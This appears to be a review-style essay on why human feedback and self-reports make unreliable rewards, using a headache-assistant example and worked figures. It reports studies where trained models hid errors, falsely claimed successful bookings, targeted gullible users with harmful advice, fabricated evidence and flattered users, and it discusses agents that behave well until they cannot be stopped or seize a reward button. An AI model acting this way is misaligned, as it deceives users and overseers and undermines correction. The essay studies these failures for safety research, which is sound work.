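Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone. They call the second *overjustification*, because the system gives up real value to make its good work visible. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if what happened determines what the person sees.

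In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. It can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with the error messages suppressed. If the installation fails with the messages suppressed, the log is the same as if the agent had skipped CUDA.

For example, suppose 60% of installations succeed. A success is worth 10, skipping is worth 0 and a visible failure is worth −10. A hidden failure is worth −12 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. When she finds nothing about CUDA in the log, she thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she values that log at 0.2 × −12 = −2.4.

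| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2.4 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors unless the user were more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure. When Lang and colleagues ran their version with a simulated user, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated. Such small artificial problems confirm the mathematics, but they can't show how often real users reward hidden failures.

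*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) places the problem in a more general theory. Ordinary RLHF in effect assumes that a person's beliefs about what the system did are correct. When they are wrong, the theory's guarantee fails and training again learns the apparent value. The paper proposes modeling the person's beliefs explicitly.

Asking people later is a simpler remedy, but it works only if they find out about the failure. Liang and colleagues distinguish Lang's problem from their own, in which shoppers mispredicted what would happen after they talked to a chatbot. A shopper will find out that her new television lacks 8K, but the woman with headaches can't feel early liver damage from the tablets, so asking her again next week is unlikely to help.

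### False beliefs about the system

A person can also misjudge behaviour she sees in full because she is wrong about what the system can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. The short road is better for a perfect driver. If a labeller picks it because she wrongly assumes the trained car will drive perfectly, the car may go over the edge.

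To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, they recruited 259 people online and divided them at random into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and hit obstacles, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

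People who had watched the bad driving favoured the cautious clips more than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen bad driving would have the stronger preference for cautious clips 31 percentage points more often than the weaker one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video.

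The result is also less secure than the p-value indicates. After quality checks and balancing the groups, the researchers analysed 138 people, barely half of those they recruited. They counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The videos could have affected who passed the checks or who felt that confident.

Preferring caution in a bad driver is sensible, so the choices are errors only when the belief about the driver's skill is false. Dandekar and colleagues measured the effect of false beliefs in a simulated grid with cliffs, where the agent took some of its steps at random. Simulated labellers assumed a particular rate of random steps. Labels based on the correct rate produced the best agent in three of the four conditions. For example, when half the steps were random, the agent's average score was −7.36 with labellers who assumed the correct rate and −8.45 with labellers who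 assumed no random steps.

People can also be wrong about the system's surroundings. In a randomised trial presented at IJCAI 2026, *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 people to help an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie without falling off a cliff. Some saw a map of grass and others a map of ice. The researchers then told some of each group that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from watching her slip.

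Participants rated how likely she was to slip on a path beside the cliff. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to make her stop and replan. The researchers scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes came to the best routes for slippery and for stable ground.

Everyone had the same goal, but the two descriptions of the ground moved people's feedback about one standard deviation apart. Their ratings of the slipping risk accounted for slightly less than half of that shift (0.46 standard deviations). The rest may reflect beliefs that a single question didn't capture, or people doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't help.

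A system that assumed these people understood the terrain would misjudge their goals. If they steered Elfie away from a safe shortcut because they thought it was icy, the system might infer that they prefer longer routes. The trial used a blunt manipulation, a simple grid and mostly university students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a real robot. But the result supports the claim that feedback reflects both what people want and what they believe.

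Both experiments collected prejudgements, and reports of outcomes are less prone to this problem. A passenger can report that the car hit a guardrail without having an opinion about its driving skill. Beliefs matter more when people have to interpret what they see. A user who thinks an assistant never makes arithmetic mistakes may report that its total is right without adding up the figures.

### A taste for agreement

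Suppose the woman thinks stress causes her headaches and asks the assistant whether she is right. It could agree or suggest that she change her flickering desk lamp. If she likes hearing that she is right, she is more likely to rate the first answer highly, whether or not it helps her headaches. Researchers call a system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when they are wrong, *sycophancy*.

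People seem to reward sycophancy. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than others. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a test in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

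These choices would mislead developers only if the goal is useful advice rather than pleasant company. Some of the 500 respondents might have answered a question about usefulness better, although the 9% gap shows that ratings of quality can also favour agreement.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree even when the facts didn't support it. The fourth had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions, but they differed a lot when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. In the main user study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it from 1 to 5.

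| Version | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% |
| Agree at any cost | 8.7% |

People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than that ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time. An already agreeable model may therefore gain little approval by agreeing more, even though it loses approval when it is made to argue.

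The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the ratings came from debates about matters such as a four-day working week, while the accuracy figures came from a separate test of factual questions. The instructions also changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. In a second study, 198 people each used one version of the model to improve their emails. A language model graded the final emails, and the grades did not differ significantly between versions.

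A reward model can learn to favour agreement from labellers' choices. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider requests in which the user has stated a false belief. They take the average log-odds that labellers prefer an answer that agrees with the belief over one that corrects it. If this average is above zero and the Bradley–Terry model fits the labellers' choices, the reward model will score agreement higher on average. A little optimisation for this reward will then make the system agree more.

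Even if labellers prefer agreement in most cases, the reward model can learn to favour correction if they reject agreement strongly enough in the rest. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The log-odds are about 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is slightly below zero, so the reward model will lean towards correction.

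Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions, using 64 answers per question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. This shows that reward models can have a bias toward agreement, but not that labellers' preferences caused all of it. A reward model that can't identify the right answer could also score agreement highly.

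They conjecture that the tilt will be greater when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake the request contains. They did not test this, but it matters for reports from users. A stranger with no theory to defend might be a better judge than the woman of whether she was right about stress.

A preference for confident or long answers would cause the same error as a preference for agreement whenever a system can become more confident or wordier without becoming more accurate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state can also bias her choices, and proposes an audit to detect this.

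### Experts, training and better instructions

Choosing reporters more carefully or preparing them better can help, even if it removes only part of these errors. In the opening example, an engineer who caught a third of the hidden failures would lower B's reported rate to 0.68, enough for A to win.

But an expert can't report a failure that leaves no trace in what she sees. She can only be more suspicious, and that has its own drawback. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log that the user would rather not see. If the expert assumes that no message means the agent skipped the installation, RLHF will train the agent to print the log every time. The right amount of suspicion depends on how often runs without a message have failed, and she can't observe that.

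Experts should have fewer false beliefs about their own subject, but a panel of neurologists may all share the same mistaken doubt about the desk lamp.

Training can change how people make comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose by the rule that a learning algorithm assumes they use. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

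People comparing two clips may follow different rules. Under *partial return*, they prefer the clip with more points. Under *regret*, they prefer the clip whose decisions are closer to the best available ones. A clip of a vehicle collecting coins while driving away from its goal may be preferred under partial return but not under regret. An algorithm that assumes one rule when people follow the other can learn the wrong goals.

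The researchers first showed groups of about 40 people each clip's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. People's choices moved towards whichever number they saw. This method works only if developers already know the correct points, so the researchers also tried two methods that don't display these numbers.

In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate either partial return or regret and practise choosing by it. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training made choices fit the intended rule better. When other participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game, only the partial-return training carried over. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Untrained people's choices were also fairly close to the regret rule already, which left less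 room for improvement.

The other method changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

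These experiments were small, with nine or ten people per group in all but the first. The statistical tests compared individual choices, many of them made by the same person, so they probably overstate how well the results would hold for other people. Still, the experiments show that developers can influence how people turn their goals into choices, and that a small change of wording can have an unintended effect.

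The algorithm didn't always learn better when people followed the assumed rule more closely. In the delivery game, partial-return training made people's choices fit that rule better, but the algorithm learned worse goals from them than from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to limits on what such choices can reveal about the points. Regret training did improve what the algorithm learned.

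Similar training might reduce duration neglect in the woman with headaches by teaching her to add up her pain minute by minute before comparing two afternoons. But it couldn't teach her to report something she can't notice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all their participants how the game worked and what each outcome was worth, so they didn't test whether training helps people who don't know these things. They also didn't test whether it reduces a preference for agreement.

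Instructions can give labellers missing facts if the developers know them. In the trial with Elfie, a few sentences about the ground substantially changed people's feedback. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about a system's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training continues. But false instructions would presumably shift feedback just as easily, so this method depends on the developers being right.

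Telling people to value accuracy may help less, since many already say they do. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Developers could ask separately whether an answer was pleasant and whether it was correct, and give the second question to someone who can check. They could also follow up on Shapira and colleagues' conjecture by having people judge answers to other people's requests.

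Developers can't tell from the reports alone whether a remedy has worked. B's reported success rate would still be 0.72 if every reported success were real. Developers would learn more by inspecting some of the computers than by collecting 10,000 more reports. One in six of B's reported successes is false, so inspecting 50 of them would reveal about eight failures that more reports would not.

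## When the system can change what people report

Users would overlook a failed installation even if no system learned from their reports, but other errors occur only because they increase a system's reward. An assistant rewarded for low pain scores might tell the woman that a 10 is for kidney stones and crushed fingers, so that she types 3 for a headache she used to call a 6. It might also thank her warmly for every low score and say nothing after a high one.

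Suppose the assistant has six hours a week to spend on her, and every Sunday she reports her comfort on a scale from 0 to 10. Every three hours of real help, such as tracking down triggers, raise both her comfort and her report by one point. Every two hours of coaxing raise her report by one point and do nothing for her comfort. If the assistant helps for h hours and coaxes for the rest, then

gain in comfort = h/3

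gain in reported comfort = h/3 + (6 − h)/2 = 3 − h/6

| Hours helping | Hours coaxing | Gain in comfort | Gain in reported comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

A system that maximises reports will coax for all six hours and leave her no better off.

Developers could have checked the reports beforehand and found nothing wrong. If they had given some users two hours of help, others four and others six, with no coaxing, each user's reported gain would have matched her real gain. But this check would have covered only the ways of raising reports that were in use at the time. When six hours are split between help and coaxing, the reported gain is 3 minus half the real gain, so the weeks with the highest reported gain have the lowest real gain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of success tends to stop being a good one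 when it becomes a target.

The result depends on whether helping or coaxing raises her reported comfort faster. If coaxing took four hours to raise it by a point instead of two, the assistant would spend all six hours helping, and its developers might conclude that comfort reports make a safe reward. That conclusion could later become false, because the assistant may get better at coaxing as it learns what she responds to, and it may run out of ways to help, since she can replace a flickering lamp only once.

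It can be hard to tell whether a system has helped a user or only coaxed a better report from her. If it reassures her that her headache will soon pass, the headache may hurt less, or she may only report less pain. Her pain score improves either way, so developers can't tell from the score which happened.

### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out what an agent can learn when its reward may be false. In their model, an agent moves between situations, called states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward:

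observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

The function C_s describes the corruption in state s. In most states it may change nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is.

They measure an agent's failure by its *regret*, the true reward it misses out on compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. Their first result is that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well in every world. Every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret that any agent could suffer.

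The proof uses a mirror image. Take any world, replace every true reward r with 1 − r, and adjust the corruption so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as before. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true total of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals possible in the first world. The highest total possible in the mirror world is then t − m, and the regrets are

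first world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. With 100 steps, a best total of 90 and a worst of 10, an agent that collects 70 has a regret of 20 in the first world and 60 in the mirror world, and no agent can get both below 40.

For comfort reports, the mirror world is one in which people type higher numbers when they feel worse. We can dismiss that world because of what we already know about people. The theorem shows that developers need knowledge of this kind before they can learn anything from reports. Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising.

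Their second, less obvious result concerns an agent that treats the observed reward as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. They assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that states with high true rewards are common. Under these assumptions, the agent does just as badly in the worst case as one that treats every observed reward as the true one.

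If ten states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the agent that weighs evidence will probably settle in the state showing 1 after visiting them all. But it would observe the same rewards if that state were really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 were really worth 1. Only two of the ten states would be corrupt in that case, yet the agent would get 0.9 less than the best available reward at every step after it settles.

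This is a worst case, and an agent with good information about which states are likely to be corrupt could do much better on average. But the observed rewards don't supply this information. An assistant designed to account for the possibility that comfort reports might be misleading still needs some way to identify the misleading ones.

### Second readings and less optimisation

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it gets no reading that contradicts the false one in the shower. Everitt and colleagues show that the problem can disappear if the agent also gets readings of a state from elsewhere, which they call *decoupled* feedback. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

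Let q be the largest number of states that could be corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it has a reading taken from a state known to be safe or readings taken from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, three readings are enough, since at least two will be correct. The average regret of the agent that treats rewards as evidence will then approach zero over time.

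The woman could likewise report her four o'clock pain three times, once to the assistant, once on a plain form from her clinic, and once to a nurse who phones. If the assistant's thanks and comments distort only the first report, the other two should still agree, and the first can be set aside.

This works when the distortion depends on where the developers take the reading. Everitt and colleagues say that this assumption suits faulty sensors, and that human error probably needs a different analysis. Influence on a person is especially hard to handle because it can affect her reports wherever she gives them. If the assistant has convinced her that a pain rating of 10 is for kidney stones, she will give the same wrong rating of 3 to the assistant, on the clinic's form and to the nurse.

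Their other remedy needs no extra readings. A *quantilising* agent doesn't go for the highest observed reward. It picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If corrupt states are rare and good ones are common, it will probably pick a good one. With the best threshold, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(share of states that are corrupt))²

| Share of states that are corrupt | Largest average regret |
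|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

The guarantee is impressive for a robot with one faulty shower, but less useful for an assistant that talks to its user all day, because nearly every conversation gives the assistant a chance to influence what she reports. An assistant that chose at random would also sometimes knowingly give her worse advice, which she might reasonably resent.

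### Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton

Silver described in a podcast how users' feedback might correct a bad reward. His example was the thought experiment in which a system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He said that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would detect people's distress as soon as it made too many paperclips and switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

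Byrnes argued in 2025 that nothing in this proposal points towards a solution. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. A reward function is computer code that turns signals such as step counts into a number. An agent can raise that number in ways its users would hate. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness might force him to exercise without end.
2. A sufficiently good planner will find those ways.
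3. Developers usually fix such behaviour by changing the reward once they notice it, as they might with a boat in a racing game that circles endlessly to collect points. A good enough planner will foresee this and behave well until they can no longer stop it.
4. So the usual fix works on weak systems and fails on strong ones, where failure could be irreversible.

The same argument applies to distress signals. An agent that loses reward when people show distress has as much reason to keep them from showing it as to keep them from becoming distressed.

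Byrnes also objects to the two-level scheme, though he allows that he may have misread Silver and Sutton's short description of it. He takes the upper level to be a small learning system inside the reward function that uses the user's verdicts of "good" and "bad" to set the weights on perhaps a hundred signals. He argues that if every possible setting of the weights produces a dangerous agent, no way of choosing the weights can make the agent safe.

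The argument depends on the claim about *every* setting, which Byrnes supports with examples and general reasoning but doesn't prove. He thinks that a safe reward function probably exists, perhaps one modelled on whatever makes people care about each other, but that nobody knows how to write it. His argument is about very capable agents that learn almost entirely by reinforcement, and he doesn't extend it to chatbots that got most of their habits from human writing.

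For a less capable agent, the scheme might work as Silver describes. Suppose the assistant spends a month coaxing high comfort reports out of the woman. If her satisfaction at the end of the month depends on how she has felt, it will be low, and training will shift weight away from those reports. But if the assistant can coax high satisfaction out of her too, training will keep whichever weights lead to the most successful coaxing.

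For such an agent, the dispute is largely about whether the upper-level signal is harder to influence than the signals it is supposed to correct, and whether it arrives in time. Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect that it is harder to influence. Satisfaction with an assistant seems easier to influence than a pain score, because a pleasant manner affects satisfaction directly.

### Does a system pursue its reward?

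Some researchers think arguments like Byrnes's misdescribe what reward does. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward isn't automatically the goal of the system that receives it. Training strengthens whatever processes in the system led to the reward, so an assistant that got its reward by helping might end up disposed to help, without aiming for high scores. People similarly refuse drugs they know would feel wonderful, because they don't want to become addicted.

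Byrnes accepts much of this. He expects such an agent to want things in the world that have usually come just before its reward. If it gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall, it will probably want the button pressed and may try to take control of it, but it won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short the wire. Similarly, the headache assistant may try to control the number the woman types.

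Coaxing doesn't require a goal, either. If the assistant happens to flatter her and she then reports high comfort, training makes flattery more likely. Turner's point is therefore reassuring only if the assistant rarely coaxes her by chance during training.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a language model discovers, by chance, ways to change what people report. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training made it behave well almost always. They then trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. The training method sampled answers at random and reinforced the ones that users liked, with no special way of searching for tricks.

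In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model mentioned the error. After training, it told them the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drugs or theft and rated it highly if it encouraged them, so it learned to do that. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme.

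Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers reran that setting with only 2% of users doing so. The rest gave sound advice better ratings. The model learned to encourage drug use among the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result held when the researchers removed the hint and left some other difference between the groups.

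Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model that targeted this 2% also scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, although it made the models look safer on the standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

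When the researchers let the model reason privately in writing before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This fits Turner's argument that training can produce manipulation without a wish for thumbs-up. But the evidence is weak, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer.

The main limitation is that all the users were simulated. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble, and they describe as unrealistic the one in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained on user feedback will learn to identify and exploit users who reward bad behaviour, if there are any, but it can't show how many there are. It also tests only evaluations of the chatbot, such as a thumbs-up, and not reports of a person's own state, such as pain, which simulated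 users don't have.

### Shorter horizons

Developers could also try to prevent manipulation by rewarding only immediate results. An assistant rewarded only for the next hour's comfort has no reason to spend weeks winning the woman's trust so that she will rate it generously in the spring. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a similar method called MONA, which gives the system no reward for a step's later effects and has an overseer judge in advance whether the step looks sensible.

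Byrnes agrees that short horizons might reduce the danger, but he thinks they give up the long-term planning that made Silver and Sutton's agents attractive. That loss would matter for an assistant that advises on headaches, because it needs a horizon of months to learn that taking painkillers often can cause more headaches. An overseer who knows this could mark down advice to take them often, but that would be prejudgement again.

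A short horizon also doesn't prevent quick manipulation. The conversations in the experiments by Williams and colleagues lasted only one or two turns. The user would discover at the airport that the booking was false, and hindsight feedback could then penalize it, but that requires a longer horizon.

### Misleading human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF training affects real people by comparing small language models before and after it on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

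The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

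The researchers trained each reading model against one of two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own.

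| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. With the specialised reward model, evaluators ended up wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, more than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

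After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas before RLHF it sometimes defended one answer and then switched to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. Its incorrect programs could pass every test a student wrote, whereas before RLHF its incorrect programs typically failed the first test.

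The student evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

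Time pressure probably made the effect larger. Three minutes isn't enough to read a passage several thousand words long, so the readers had to rely partly on the model's argument. With an hour, they might have caught many of the fabrications. But in everyday use, people often rate chatbots in less than three minutes.

In the experiment, the model led evaluators to wrong judgments by giving them false or misleading evidence. They were judging whether answers to someone else's questions were correct, not reporting their own experiences.

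A related problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in trials with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

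OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case can't show how much the thumbs contributed. They were also evaluations.

### Influence through the choice of answers

A system can also bias feedback without misleading anyone, because in RLHF it writes the answers that people choose between. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*. When a request contained "can you", the model was about equally likely to give a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

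The ranking favoured good answers, which tended to contain the keyword. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained it, and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When people ranked answers in the same way, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the answer without "AI" 79% of the time when the answers had similar content.

The reward model couldn't distinguish answers picked for their quality from answers picked for the keyword. Before RLHF, 19% of the model's answers to a varied set of requests contained "AI", and afterwards nearly all did. Hahm and colleagues also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation, by having a reward model pick the best of several answers.

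When answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, picking the best of 16 didn't make the keyword more common. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, its frequency rose from 11% to 33%. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually suppressed the keyword, but the answers then improved more slowly.

Hahm and colleagues say it remains open whether this happens in ordinary training, where nobody builds the link on purpose. Their experiment is about evaluations, but reports of experience seem vulnerable to the same problem. If an assistant's best headache advice always comes with a recommendation for one brand of tablet, the woman's pain will fall and she will honestly say so. Her 3 shows that the afternoon went well, not that the brand helped, yet training may reinforce the whole message. Developers could separate the effect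 of the brand from that of the advice by choosing the brand at random.

### Testing pain reports for influence

None of these studies collected a real person's report of how she felt, so they don't show how far a system could push a pain score. Pain scores may be harder to influence than evaluations. The readers believed invented evidence because they didn't have time to check the passage, but the woman doesn't need the assistant to tell her whether her head hurts. Still, the assistant could probably influence her rating of the pain more easily than her knowledge that she has it.

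Developers can test for some of this influence by choosing at random each afternoon whether the assistant asks for her score or she enters it on a plain form that shows no comment or thanks. If the assistant's manner when asking affects her answers, the two sets of scores will have different averages. If scores vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 63 afternoons of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap. Developers would have to keep the form's scores out of the reward, or training would start to influence those too.

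The form won't detect a lasting change in how she uses the scale, because she will use it the same way everywhere. To detect one, developers could occasionally ask her to rate a fixed description, such as a headache that makes reading impossible but still lets someone walk to the shops. If she rates that headache a 6 in January and a 3 in June, she is using the scale differently, and some of the improvement in her own scores may come from that change.

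## Treating reports as evidence about something unobserved

Suppose the woman rated a fixed description of a headache 6 in January and rates it 3 in June. The assistant's developers can still use her June scores by reading a 3 from June as they would have read a 6 from January. But the assistant's task then changes from getting her to type low numbers to estimating her pain from the numbers and reducing the pain.

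For this the developers need a *reporter model*, which is an explicit assumption about how the target and the reporter's beliefs and habits produce the report. "By June she types half of what she would have typed in January" is a crude one. Bayes' rule combines the model with what the system already believed:

P(target | report) = P(report | target) × P(target) / P(report)

P(target) is the probability the system assigned to a particular level of pain before she answered. P(report | target), which comes from the reporter model, is the probability that she would give this answer if her pain were at that level. P(report) is the probability of this answer averaged over every level her pain might be at.

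The rule works for any kind of report. In the earlier installation example, action B succeeded 60% of the time, but users overlooked 30% of its failures and so reported success 72% of the time. When a user reports that B worked, the probability that it did is 1 × 0.60 / 0.72, or about 0.83. If the report itself were the reward, the assistant would get a full point. With the reporter model, it would get 0.83 of a point, and its average reward over many installations would be 0.60, the true success rate.

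### Correcting the 0.72

Developers can also correct the overall rate directly. If m is the share of failures that users report as successes, then

reported rate = true rate + (1 − true rate) × m

With a reported rate of 0.72 and a known m of 0.30,

true rate = (0.72 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.60

B now ranks below action A, which works 70% of the time, so the developers choose correctly even though the users are no more observant than before.

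The correction depends entirely on the 0.30, which the reports can't supply. Other values fit them equally well:

| Failures reported as successes | True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 44% | 0.50 | 0.72 |

If developers start out considering these three possibilities equally likely, a million reports should not change that, because all three predict the same reports. But the choice between A and B depends on which possibility is true, since B is better only if users overlook fewer than about 7% of its failures.

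Developers therefore need information from outside the reports. If every reported failure is real, inspecting 100 of the reported successes would let them estimate the true rate at about 0.60, give or take 0.05. They could also give willing testers a version of the software that never works and count how many report that it works.

Reports can sometimes rule out a reporter model. If users report 30% of all failures as successes, no action can have a reported success rate below 30%. An action with a reported success rate of 10% would show that the 30% figure is too high, at least for that action.

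### Telling wants from mistakes

An inspector can open a computer to see whether an installation worked, but nobody can directly inspect what a person wants, and the ambiguity about it is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that tries to infer someone's goals from her behaviour. They call whatever turns her goals into actions her *planner*. The planner includes her skill, biases and mistakes, so it plays the same role as a reporter model.

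They make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the system already knows what she would do in every situation. It still can't tell what she wants. Take a woman who swallows a painkiller whenever her head hurts. Her behaviour fits all of these accounts:

- She wants less pain and chooses well.
- She wants more pain and chooses as badly as she can.
- She wants nothing in particular and takes tablets out of habit.
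- She wants to do exactly what she is doing at each moment, for its own sake.

The general proof is that for any goal, there is a possible planner that ignores the goal and produces a person's actual behaviour. More observation can't identify her goal, since the system already predicts her behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann claim that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't work for inferring what a person wants. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An account on which a person wants more pain is about as simple as the sensible one, on which she wants less, because it only adds two minus signs, one to her goal and one to the planner that turns the goal into actions.

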